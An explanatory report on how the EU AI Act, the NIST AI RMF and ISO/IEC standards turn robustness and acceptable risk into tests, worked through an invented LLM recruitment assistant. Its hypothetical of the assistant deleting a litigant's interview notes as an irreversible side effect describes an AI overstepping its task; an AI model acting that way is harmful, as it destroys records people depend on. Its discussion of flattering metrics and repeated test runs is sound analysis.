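# How the EU AI Act, the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC standards turn safety, security and privacy into testable requirements

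## The law, the framework and the standards, and the steps from a property to a test

The EU AI Act, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) and the ISO/IEC standards on artificial intelligence all set out qualities that an AI system should have. The Act is binding European law. The AI RMF is a voluntary framework published by the US government. The ISO/IEC standards are technical documents that national standards bodies agree on internationally and that companies mostly adopt by choice. All of them rely on words such as "robust", "secure" and "privacy-enhanced". Two companies can both call their systems robust and mean different things, so the word does little to constrain them until somebody has decided what to measure, what result is good enough, who reviews the result and what happens to a system that falls short.

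### Who wrote them and whom they bind

The European Parliament and the Council adopted the AI Act on 13 June 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts start to apply on different dates. The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, which the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists as unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. The Act bans practices at the unacceptable level, such as social scoring. High-risk systems may go on the market if they meet a long set of design requirements.

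A system becomes high-risk in one of two ways. Annex III to the Act lists high-risk uses, such as scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan and sorting CVs. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices, toys and lifts. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires third-party assessment. Most duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The deployer, who uses the system under their own authority, has fewer duties. The requirements for the system are in Articles 9 to 15, which cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, logging, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 applies to the provider's organisation, which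 must run a quality management system.

NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is an agency of the US Department of Commerce. Its staff do measurement science and write guidance; they do not license or fine AI companies. Congress directed the agency to produce a voluntary framework for AI risk, and NIST published version 1.0 in January 2023, for any organisation that designs, builds, deploys or uses AI. The framework names seven characteristics of a trustworthy system:

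- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

NIST presents these as qualities to weigh against one another, because improving one can weaken another. For instance, a technique that protects the privacy of people in a dataset may make the system less accurate.

The NIST AI RMF organises the work into four functions. "Govern" covers the organisation's policies, roles and lines of responsibility. Under "map", staff establish what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Under "measure", they choose metrics and test the system. Under "manage", they decide what to do about the risks that testing has found, including whether to switch the system off. NIST divides the functions into 72 subcategories, each a one-sentence outcome. One outcome under "measure"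 is that the privacy risk of the system "is examined and documented", with no metric or threshold specified. An organisation that examined and documented a serious privacy risk but did nothing about it would satisfy this subcategory, though it would fall short under "manage".

NIST is revising version 1.0. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to revise the framework and remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Since an executive order of September 2026, US federal agencies have called all AI "super intelligence", or SI. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), last modified on 30 September 2026, has the new name in its title but still links to the framework as the "AI Risk Management Framework". The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order did not change the legal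 definition of AI. "SI" in a US government document from late 2026 therefore means ordinary AI and does not imply superhuman ability.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are non-governmental bodies whose members come from national standards organisations. By July 2026, their joint committee on AI had published 44 standards and was preparing 48 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's official standards portal. ISO/IEC standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

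The documents serve different purposes, which are often unclear from their titles. ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance on managing AI risk. It is written with "should", so an organisation can adopt the parts it likes, and no auditor can certify anyone against it. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, meaning that it covers how an organisation runs its processes. Its requirements use "shall", so an outside auditor can check each one and issue or refuse a certificate. Another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the auditors. A 42001 certificate shows that a company has a working process for managing AI, but not that any particular system is accurate or hard to attack. Methods for testing those properties are in other documents, such as the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks.

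### A recruitment assistant

For example, an employer might connect a recruitment assistant built on a large language model to a mailbox and the applicant database. The assistant reads CVs, ranks the applicants, emails them and deletes their records when the retention period ends. The company that sells the assistant under its own name is the provider, and the employer is the deployer.

The AI Act classifies this system as high-risk, and the European Commission lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example. The Act exempts Annex III systems from this classification if they pose no significant risk, such as a tool that only converts CVs into a common file format, but a provider who relies on the exemption must document why it applies. Systems that profile people do not qualify, and ranking applicants by their personal histories is very likely profiling. An American employer with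 the same assistant could work through the NIST framework, but the framework itself is voluntary. The vendor could seek ISO/IEC 42001 certification in either place.

An irreversible side effect is a change that is not part of the system's task and that is impossible or prohibitively difficult to undo. If the assistant deletes a file on the day its retention period ends, the deletion is permanent but part of its task, so it is not a side effect. If the assistant also deletes the interview notes of a rejected applicant who is suing the employer, and no backup exists, that deletion is an irreversible side effect. A bad ranking is a different kind of error, because the employer can run the ranking again, at least until someone acts on it. A mistaken rejection email is harder to classify. The employer can follow it with an apology and an invitation, which repairs most of the damage unless the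 applicant has accepted another job in the meantime.

### From a property to a consequence

Turning a property into a test that matters takes seven steps. Suppose the vendor wants to show that the recruitment assistant is robust.

1. Named property: robustness, the ability to keep performing as intended under errors, faults and unusual inputs.
2. Requirement: the provider must ensure that an applicant's rank does not depend on the layout of the CV.
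3. Measurement: the provider takes 1,000 CVs, saves each in a second layout, ranks both versions and counts the applicants who move by more than ten places.
4. Acceptance criterion: the result the test must reach for the system to pass, say no more than 10 such applicants in the 1,000.
5. Recorded evidence: the provider keeps the CVs, the version of the model, the settings and the results, so that someone else can repeat the count.
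6. Check: the provider's own staff or an outside body goes through the evidence.
7. Consequence: if the assistant fails, the provider repairs it, keeps it off the market or pays a fine.

The figures are invented, because none of the three instruments gives any for a case like this. Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the provider has to work out what is appropriate for ranking job applicants.

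A gap at any step weakens the others. Without an acceptance criterion, a provider can get a poor result and still truthfully report that it tested for robustness. The same is largely true if the provider picks the criterion after seeing the result. If the evidence is thin, whoever checks the result has to trust the provider, and if the result has no consequence, even a careful test changes nothing for the applicants.

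| Step | EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | NIST AI RMF 1.0 | ISO/IEC standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named property | Yes, in Articles 9 to 15 | Yes, seven characteristics | Yes, with definitions |
| Requirement | Binding | Voluntary outcomes | "Shall" in 42001, "should" in 23894 |
| Measurement | Mostly left to standards and providers | Left to the organisation | Methods for some properties |
| Acceptance criterion | "Appropriate" level; no figures | Left to the organisation | Mostly left to the organisation |
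| Recorded evidence | Technical documentation and logs | Voluntary documentation | Required in 42001 |
| Check | The provider or an outside body | None required | An auditor, if the organisation wants a certificate |
| Consequence | Correction, withdrawal from the market, fines | None | No certificate, or loss of it |

The Act is strongest at the two ends of the table, where it names properties and attaches penalties. It gives little detail in the middle rows, which cover how to measure a property and how much is enough. The other two instruments mostly leave those decisions to the organisation that built or uses the system. European lawmakers deliberately left most of this detail out of the Act because they expected a special class of standards to supply it.

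### How a harmonised standard gets its legal force

A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request to give technical detail to a law. For decades, EU product laws have stated the essential requirements and left engineers to write the specifications. For the AI Act, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and electrotechnical standardisation, to write these standards. They had set up a joint technical committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, with experts from industry, academia and civil society.

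In its FAQ on the process, the European Commission lists ten areas in which it has requested standards: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a system meets the legal requirements. Commission officials observe JTC 21's meetings but do not draft the standards. After CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission reviews it against the Act. If the standard passes, the Commission adopts a decision that cites it in the EU's Official Journal, and an annex to the standard shows which of its clauses correspond to which legal requirements.

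A finished standard has no legal effect until it is cited. After that, a system that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity under Article 40 of the Act, which means that authorities must take the system to meet the requirements the standard covers, and only those, unless someone shows otherwise. The European Commission describes this as shifting the burden of proof to public authorities. In its revised request to CEN and CENELEC, the Commission wrote that conformity with a standard "or parts thereof" counts for the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 that those parts cover.

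If the Official Journal cites a standard on logging and the vendor of the recruitment assistant follows it, an authority that finds the logs inadequate would have to prove that they breach the Act. Following the logging standard would not help the vendor if the authority questioned the accuracy of the rankings. The vendor may also ignore the standard and show compliance by its own methods, at its own expense and with less certainty about the outcome.

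What it takes to get the presumption therefore depends largely on what the engineers write. If a standard prescribes a test and a passing score, a system gets the presumption by reaching that score. If the standard tells the provider to choose a suitable threshold and record the reasons, doing so is enough, and the missing row in the table is still empty.

An international standard can become a European one under agreements between the standards bodies, and the European Commission prefers that route where the content fits. The Commission found, however, that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the Act requires, so it requested a separate European standard. A company with a 42001 certificate may well find the European standard easier to meet, but the certificate does not give it a presumption of conformity with the Act.

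The arrangement gives committees of experts, many of them employed by companies that the Act regulates, a large part in deciding what the law requires in practice. The EU's Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry into the process. The European Commission had to answer questions about its role in reviewing the standards, transparency and who gets to take part. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness in how committees develop the standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

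### Missed deadlines and new dates

The standards were supposed to be ready before the legal duties applied. The Commission sent its request in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed it. The Commission updated the request in June 2025 and moved the deadline to August 2025, which they also missed, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service last updated in October 2026. The high-risk requirements would have started to apply on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I systems, with almost no finished standards to support them.

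The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved the dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for those under Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. The reasons in its preamble include late standards and the slow creation of national authorities and conformity assessment arrangements. The regulation also stops the Act from applying directly to machinery and leaves the Commission to write matching AI requirements into the machinery law.

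The official text of the amendment records Parliament's vote on 16 June 2026, the Council's decision on 29 June and the signature on 8 July. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's approval on the day it happened. The European Parliament timeline says the amendment passed on 29 May, which is probably a slip for 29 June. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. According to the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the regulation, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for Annex III systems were originally due to begin.

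The delay has not satisfied everyone who wanted the Act relaxed. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that they mainly give the EU more time. Raposo considers the Act too demanding of high-risk systems, but a reader who considers it too lenient could also agree that the amendment mainly gains time, because it postpones the requirements for these systems without specifying how accurate or robust they must be.

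The new dates are also fixed. In November 2025, the Commission had proposed that the duties begin once standards and other support were ready, and no later than the same two dates. In the final version, the duties begin on those dates whether or not the standards exist. The preamble urges the Commission to have supporting measures in place in time, and the Act allows it to write its own "common specifications" if the standards are not ready.

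A provider that has lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the deadline may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. For example, a vendor who sells the first copy of the recruitment assistant to a private employer in November 2027 could keep selling that version. This exemption may be less useful than it seems, because vendors of software built on language models tend to replace the underlying model often, and each replacement may count as a significant design change.

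One standard, EN 18286, has completed the whole process. It sets requirements for an AI provider's quality management system. Its dates also vary between sources, mainly because the sources date different events. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, from the digital regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert, dates its formal adoption to 12 July. It had been published by 30 July, when CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication and called it the first harmonised standard for the Act. It did not yet carry a presumption of conformity. Digital Policy Alert records that the standard was cited in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The Parliament's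 timeline dates the standard's publication to October, presumably referring to this citation.

By late October 2026, EN 18286 was still the only one. It mainly supports Article 17, the duty to run a quality management system, so it concerns how the vendor of the recruitment assistant organises its work much more than how well the assistant ranks people. The vendor has only drafts for the requirements on the system itself. These carry the prefix prEN and can still change. Portail Qualité's list includes prEN 18228 on risk management, prEN 18282 on cybersecurity, prEN 18284 on datasets and the three parts of prEN 18229, on logging, transparency and human oversight. A vendor can design to these drafts now but may have to redo the work, and they will give no presumption of conformity until the Commission has cited the finished versions.

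## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

The invented robustness test for the recruitment assistant had a pass mark of 10 applicants in 1,000. Whoever chooses such a figure has to defend it, usually with a judgment about risk that weighs how often an error may happen against how much harm it does. Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make that judgment and test against it. NIST and the ISO/IEC guidance on AI risk also call for such a judgment, but they define risk differently.

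### Article 9, step by step

Article 9 requires the provider to run and update a risk management system throughout the AI system's life. The Digital Omnibus postponed this duty but did not change its wording. The European Commission's *Article 9*, an online edition of the text as of 27 July 2026, shows no amendments.

The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when the system is used as intended. For the recruitment assistant, these might include rejecting qualified applicants, ranking women below equally qualified men, and emailing one applicant's medical history to another. The provider then estimates and evaluates the risks, both for intended use and for reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use outside the intended purpose that results from predictable human behaviour. For example, a vendor may intend the ranking only as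 an aid to recruiters, but it can foresee that a busy employer will let the assistant reject everyone below fiftieth place. The provider must also evaluate any further risks revealed by data from the system's use once it is on the market, and consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups, such as school leavers applying for apprenticeships.

The provider then eliminates or reduces these risks through design as far as is technically feasible, adds controls where appropriate for those it cannot eliminate, and gives deployers information and, if necessary, training. As a design measure, the vendor could strip photographs and birth dates from CVs before the model processes them. As a control, it could make a recruiter confirm each rejection before the email goes out. It could also warn employers that it has tested the assistant only on CVs in German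 and English. Article 9 puts design first, because it reserves controls for risks "that cannot be eliminated". The German engineering association VDE, however, finds no order of priority in the article and attributes the three-stage order to the draft European standard on risk management.

Some risk will remain, and the provider may go ahead only if this residual risk, both from each hazard and for the system overall, "is judged to be acceptable". The wording leaves out who judges. In practice the provider does, since it runs the whole process, although a public authority can later disagree.

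Article 9 is also limited to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design, development or technical information. Read literally, it would exclude a serious risk that nobody knows how to reduce, and the provider would never have to judge that risk acceptable. That would be a strange result for a law on high-risk systems. The duty to judge the overall residual risk suggests that such a risk should count, but the text does not settle the matter.

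Finally, before the system goes on the market, the provider tests it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. A probabilistic threshold is a limit on how often something may happen, such as one wrong rejection per 1,000 qualified applicants. The provider itself has to choose the threshold before the test.

To turn an acceptable risk into an error-rate threshold, the vendor has to know, or limit, how many people the system will process. Suppose the vendor decides that an employer should wrongly reject no more than two qualified applicants a year. For an employer with 2,000 qualified applicants a year, the threshold is 1 in 1,000. At the same rate, a company with 50,000 would wrongly reject 50 a year, so the error rate alone does not show how much harm the system does.

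### How far a provider has to go

The Commission's original 2021 proposal was stricter on paper, because it required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, argued that this test was unworkable. Their evidence came from medical devices, where EU law uses the same phrase. In 2010 the Commission objected to the risk management standard for medical devices, EN ISO 14971, because it let manufacturers weigh costs. ISO, working with the Commission, then clarified that manufacturers in Europe could not take economic considerations into account. The industry group for device certification bodies reported that manufacturers no longer knew where to stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised clients to keep weighing costs but to record the calculation in a separate document.

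The European Parliament proposed that providers reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" and that residual risks be "reasonably judged to be acceptable". The final Act keeps the first phrase but drops "reasonably" from the second, so it is unclear whether a provider may stop when the next safety measure becomes too expensive. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann reads Article 9(5) as a version of the safety regulation standard "as low as reasonably practicable". This standard requires a company to keep reducing a risk until the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The reading is plausible but not certain, because Article 9 does not use the standard's wording or mention cost.

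The choice of standard can change what the vendor has to build. Suppose a second check of every rejected CV would cost €30,000 a year and prevent 20 wrong rejections, each of which does €1,000 of harm. The benefit is €20,000, so under an ordinary cost-benefit test the vendor could skip the check. Under "as low as reasonably practicable", which requires a safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, the vendor would probably have to add the check, because it costs only one and a half times the benefit. If the rule were "as far as possible", regardless of cost, the vendor would need the check even if it cost €3 million a year. The first two results depend on the €1,000 figure, and there is no agreed way to price the loss of a fair chance at a job, let alone discrimination.

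### What the draft standard adds

Teichmann notes that the Act sets no numeric thresholds for harms such as bias or intrusion into privacy, and expects standards bodies and regulators to work out acceptable levels over time. The May 2026 draft of prEN 18228, the standard for Article 9, requires providers to establish "objective criteria for risk acceptability" but "does not specify acceptable ..." (CEN-CENELEC, *AI Risk Management*, 2026).

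The draft does supply a procedure, based on product safety. It makes management responsible for the policy for setting the criteria for acceptable risk, and it has separate processes for criteria on individual residual risks and on the overall residual risk. The provider keeps a risk management file that includes a written test plan. Annexes give examples of hazards and discuss how to set criteria where a system interferes with fundamental rights. Damage to property, including data, counts as harm if it can affect people's health, safety or rights. If the recruitment assistant deleted interview notes that an applicant needed for a lawsuit, that would probably qualify.

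An "objective" criterion can still be lenient. If the vendor allows 100 wrong rejections per 1,000 qualified applicants and defines how to count them, two inspectors can agree on whether the assistant passes and also agree that the limit is far too high. The draft's main safeguard is that the provider must take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which means current, generally accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest research. Fraser and Bello y Villarino found that a very similar definition in a Commission document was vague to the point of being circular, because it is unclear whether standards follow the state of the art or determine it. If most recruitment assistants wrongly reject 3% of qualified applicants, that rate may come to be seen as good practice whether or not applicants should have to accept it.

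The draft is also late. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a catalogue page for the standard, shows it went out for public enquiry on 7 May 2026, almost 15 months after the due date. In Germany, the comment period ran from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the national standards body. The catalogue lists publication for 30 March 2027, which would leave the Commission eight months to review and cite the standard before the duties for Annex III systems begin. EN 18286 took about three months from publication to citation, so the schedule is possible if there are no further delays.

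If the Commission cites prEN 18228 in its current form, a vendor could set its own threshold for acceptable risk and claim the presumption of conformity. An authority might respond that the presumption covers the procedure but not the threshold.

### Risk to the organisation and risk to the applicant

NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk is acceptable. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI RMF, explains that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", which means an organisation's readiness to bear a risk to achieve its objectives. Where no law or sector guideline sets a level, the organisation should define a reasonable one. Under the "govern" function, NIST also bases the amount of risk management an organisation does on its risk tolerance. However, if a system presents unacceptable risks, for example because severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks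 are present, development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage them.

NIST also observes that residual risk directly affects users and other people. This fits poorly with the definition of risk tolerance, under which the employer decides how much risk it is ready to bear, even though the applicants bear much of that risk and have no say in the decision.

ISO/IEC 23894 applies the process in ISO 31000, ISO's general risk management standard, to AI. An organisation sets the context and its risk criteria, then identifies, analyses and evaluates its risks, treats them, and monitors the results. It keeps records and consults the people concerned throughout. Both standards define risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, and the organisation decides how much risk it will take in relation to its objectives.

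| | What "risk" means | Whose losses count | Who sets the acceptable level |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act and prEN 18228 | Probability of harm combined with its severity | People whose health, safety or rights are at stake | The provider, subject to the authorities |
| NIST AI RMF | Probability of an event combined with the size of its consequences, good or bad | Individuals, groups, organisations, society and the environment | The organisation, within the law |
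| ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO 31000 | Effect of uncertainty on objectives, good or bad | The organisation, and others as far as its objectives include them | The organisation |

The first and last rows differ more than they appear to. Suppose 400 people apply for one post, 50 of them are qualified, and the assistant wrongly rejects 10 of the 50. The employer can still choose from 40 qualified people and will very likely hire a good one, so the errors barely affect its objective, but each of the 10 has lost any chance of the job. Conversely, if the assistant breaks down for two days, the employer may lose money on a delayed appointment while the applicants hardly notice.

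Lawsuits and fines usually turn only a fraction of the applicants' losses into losses for the employer. Suppose the assistant wrongly rejects 100 people a year, each rejection does €1,000 of harm, and one of the 100 finds out, sues and wins €5,000. The applicants have lost €100,000 in total, and the employer has lost €5,000 plus legal fees. A risk register that counted only the employer's losses would record a twentieth of the harm, before legal fees.

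An employer can bring harm to applicants within the ISO definition of risk by making their fair treatment one of its objectives. ISO/IEC 23894 advises organisations to consider consequences for individuals and society as well as for the business, but the employer still chooses the objective and how much weight to give it. Because the ISO definition includes good effects, the employer can also weigh faster hiring against the harm to rejected applicants. Under the AI Act's definition, the time saved does not reduce the risk to applicants, though a provider might still cite it to argue that the risk is acceptable.

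A vendor therefore has to estimate the harm to applicants separately, because a corporate risk register that rates the assistant "low" does not show that it meets Article 9. prEN 18228 seems to have been revised to make this clear. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) described an earlier version whose risks included potential impacts on organisations, and reported that a revised scope was awaiting approval. The May draft states that it is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations".

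### How many clean tests it takes

Once the vendor has a threshold, it needs enough tests to show that the assistant meets it. If the threshold is one wrong rejection per 1,000 qualified applicants, 100 tests without an error would prove little, because an assistant that wrongly rejects 1 in 100 has a 37% chance of achieving the same result.

If a system fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

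(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, the vendor needs about 3,000 clean tests (exactly 2,995). A rate of 1 in 10,000 takes nearly 30,000. Failures increase the number of tests needed. With one wrong rejection, the vendor would need about 4,740 tests to support the same 1 in 1,000 rate, and with two, about 6,300.

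The 95% means that an assistant with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would produce such a clean run at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the assistant is good enough. The 5% limit also applies only to a single attempt. If the vendor adjusts the assistant after every failed run and tries again with fresh CVs, but the true rate stays at 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one clean run in ten attempts is 40%. Seeing only the last run would mislead an inspector. Article 9 requires thresholds to be set in advance but does not mention repeated attempts, so a careful test plan would limit and record them.

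Good systems can also fail this test. An assistant with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000, half the threshold, would complete 2,995 tests without an error only 22% of the time. To pass reliably, a vendor needs either a much better assistant or a larger test that allows a few errors.

To measure wrong rejections, all 3,000 test cases must be qualified applicants, because only they can be wrongly rejected. If one applicant in five is qualified, people have to assess about 15,000 CVs to find enough. At five minutes each, that takes 1,250 hours. The assessors will also disagree about who is qualified, probably much more often than once in 1,000, so the test may not be precise enough to check the threshold.

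A limit of 2% would be more realistic. If the assistant wrongly rejected 40 of 3,000 qualified applicants, or 1.3%, the upper bound would be about 1.7%, so the assistant would pass. The vendor could justify the 2% limit by measuring how often human recruiters make the same mistake. NIST recommends this kind of human baseline for systems that replace human decisions, but warns that it is hard to establish because AI systems carry out tasks differently from people.

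The tests must also be independent. If the vendor saves each of 300 people's CVs in ten layouts, it has 3,000 files but something closer to 300 tests, and 300 clean tests support a bound of only 1 in 100. The bound is also weaker for small groups. If 100 of the 3,000 applicants have a disability, a clean run gives a bound of about 3% for them, thirty times the overall figure. A vendor that wants to rule out discrimination needs enough tests for each group it is worried about.

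### When real applicants differ from the test

The bound holds only for applicants like those in the test. Suppose the vendor tests the assistant on 3,000 qualified applicants, all with domestic diplomas, and it makes no mistakes. A hospital then uses it to hire nurses. Five per cent of the qualified applicants have foreign diplomas, and the assistant wrongly rejects 30% of them because it does not recognise their qualifications. The overall rate of wrong rejections is 0.05 × 0.30, or 1.5%, which is 15 times the vendor's correctly calculated bound. Testing another 30,000 applicants with domestic diplomas would tighten the bound but still not reveal the fault.

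If the test included only three foreign diplomas, the assistant would have a 34% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) of getting all three right, and the vendor could easily miss the problem. To make that unlikely, the vendor would have to suspect beforehand that foreign diplomas matter and include many more.

NIST warns that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in real use. The AI Act addresses this partly through the system's intended purpose. A vendor that has tested its hiring assistant only on office jobs in one country can say so in the instructions. Using the assistant to hire nurses would then fall outside the intended purpose, though it might still be foreseeable misuse. Article 9 also allows testing in real-world conditions and requires the provider to look for new risks in data gathered once the system is on the market.

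For wrong rejections, that data has to be collected deliberately, because an employer sees how the people it hired perform but almost never learns about the good applicants it turned away. The vendor or the employer would have to draw a random sample of rejected CVs, say 200 a month, and have recruiters reassess them without seeing the assistant's ranking. This would cost little compared with the original test and have a good chance of exposing the hospital's problem within a few months.

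### Whether "acceptable" is too vague to enforce

To penalise the vendor, an authority must show that a residual risk was not acceptable or a threshold not appropriate. Neither the Act nor the draft standard gives figures, and the vendor has written its own criteria, which raises the concern that Article 9 cannot be enforced. The medical-device episode that Fraser and Bello y Villarino describe partly supports this concern, since even the strict-sounding "as far as possible" left companies unsure what was required and encouraged some to hide their reasoning.

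No single acceptable failure rate could fit every high-risk system. Many applicants would accept a recruitment assistant that wrongly rejected 1 in 1,000 of them. The same rate would be intolerable in an AI safety component for a lift, because a lift that makes 500 trips a day would have a safety failure every other day on average.

But the reply only rules out a single number for all uses. Lawmakers could set a number for each use, as the EU does for pesticide residues, where the limit depends on both the pesticide and the food. Such limits could soon become too lax because systems improve quickly, and NIST points out that people can game a measurement or rely on it in unexpected ways. For example, a vendor could meet a legal limit on wrong rejections by making the assistant reject hardly anyone, which would leave the employer with no useful ranking. These drawbacks are reasons to choose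 the metrics carefully and revise them often, but they do not show that the provider should choose the limit alone.

Authorities can enforce parts of Article 9 even though the law sets no numerical threshold. An inspector can check whether the provider fixed a threshold before the test, gave reasons for it, considered foreseeable misuse and reported every run. A provider with no threshold is in breach however "appropriate" is interpreted. An extreme threshold would also be hard to defend. If competing assistants wrongly reject 2% of qualified applicants, a provider that allows 30% will struggle to call the risk acceptable. But an authority would have very little basis for requiring 1% rather than 3%, so Article 9 leaves most of the choice of level to the provider.

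Courts may narrow that range over time, much as they have worked out what "reasonable care" means in negligence law. They cannot start doing so for the recruitment assistant until the duties apply in December 2027, and the first judgments will take longer. Guidance for particular sectors could come sooner. NIST's overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, announces an April 2026 concept note for a profile on AI in critical infrastructure. The profile is meant to point operators to specific practices, but it too would be voluntary. Fraser and Bello y Villarino want regulators to issue detailed guidance or help judge what risk is acceptable, and they want the people affected to have meaningful input. For recruitment, that could mean asking applicants' representatives, before the vendor writes its test plan, how many wrong rejections are too many.

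## Testing accuracy and robustness

A limit on wrong rejections covers how the recruitment assistant performs on applications like those in the vendor's test, but employers will also give it blurred scans, half-empty forms and CVs in formats the vendor never tried. Article 15 of the AI Act covers both situations by requiring high-risk systems to be accurate and to stay accurate when something goes wrong. Its fifth paragraph also requires protection against deliberate attacks.

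### Accuracy, as the provider defines it

The first paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 15* requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and consistent performance throughout the system's lifecycle. A vendor can measure how many qualified applicants the assistant finds, but no test can settle whether that number is appropriate. That is the same judgment about acceptable risk that Article 9 leaves to the provider.

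Consistency is easier to measure, but it first needs a definition. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, object that the Act defines neither "consistent" nor "lifecycle". They suggest reading consistency as low variance over time. An assistant that finds 92% of qualified applicants every month would then be consistent, while one that alternates between 99% and 85% would not, although both average 92%. Some variation is due to chance. With 100 qualified applicants a month and a true rate of 92%, most months will fall between about 87% and 97%. An assistant that finds only 60% every month is also consistent, so variance is only useful together with a minimum rate.

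The word "lifecycle" could include the design phase, when there is no finished system to measure. This doubt matters less in practice because Article 2(8) exempts testing and development before a system goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A provider can safely plan for accuracy during design and demonstrate it from the first sale onwards.

The second paragraph requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, so a provider cannot breach it. The third is the easiest to enforce. It requires providers to declare the levels of accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use, so an inspector can check that the figures are there and repeat the measurement. Article 13 extends the declaration to robustness and cybersecurity. But the provider can choose a metric that hides a bad result. In the following invented test, 50 of 1,000 applicants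 are qualified, and the vendor runs the assistant on clean CVs and then on poor scans of the same CVs.

| | Clean CVs | Poor scans |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants invited | 45 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Unqualified applicants rejected | 945 of 950 | 945 of 950 |
| Share of all decisions that are correct | 99.0% | 97.5% |
| Share of qualified applicants found | 90% | 60% |

On poor scans, the share of qualified applicants the assistant finds falls by 30 points. Accuracy, which in machine learning usually means the share of correct decisions, falls by only 1.5 points, because 95% of applicants are unqualified and the assistant still rejects almost all of them. An assistant that rejected everyone would be 95% accurate regardless of scan quality.

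Nolte and colleagues criticise the Act for leaving accuracy undefined, and they list "robustness hacking", or picking a metric that makes the system look good, as a subject for future research. The best reply is their own reading of Article 15. The article refers to "relevant accuracy metrics" in the plural, so accuracy is a goal that providers can measure in different ways, and a metric that suits a CV ranker may be wrong for a medical scanner. Annex IV narrows the choice a little by requiring figures for specific groups of people as well as an overall figure. Even so, a vendor could truthfully declare 97.5% for the poor scans. A standard could prevent most of this without setting any threshold, by requiring providers to report each type of error separately.

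### Errors, faults and feedback loops

Under the fourth paragraph, systems must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", including those caused by people and other systems. The vendor could test this by damaging 500 CV files and counting how many the assistant still ranks correctly, how many it passes to a recruiter and how many it puts at the bottom of the list without flagging a problem. The last group is the harmful one. The counts do not show whether the assistant is as resilient as possible, because the vendor could nearly always add another safeguard.

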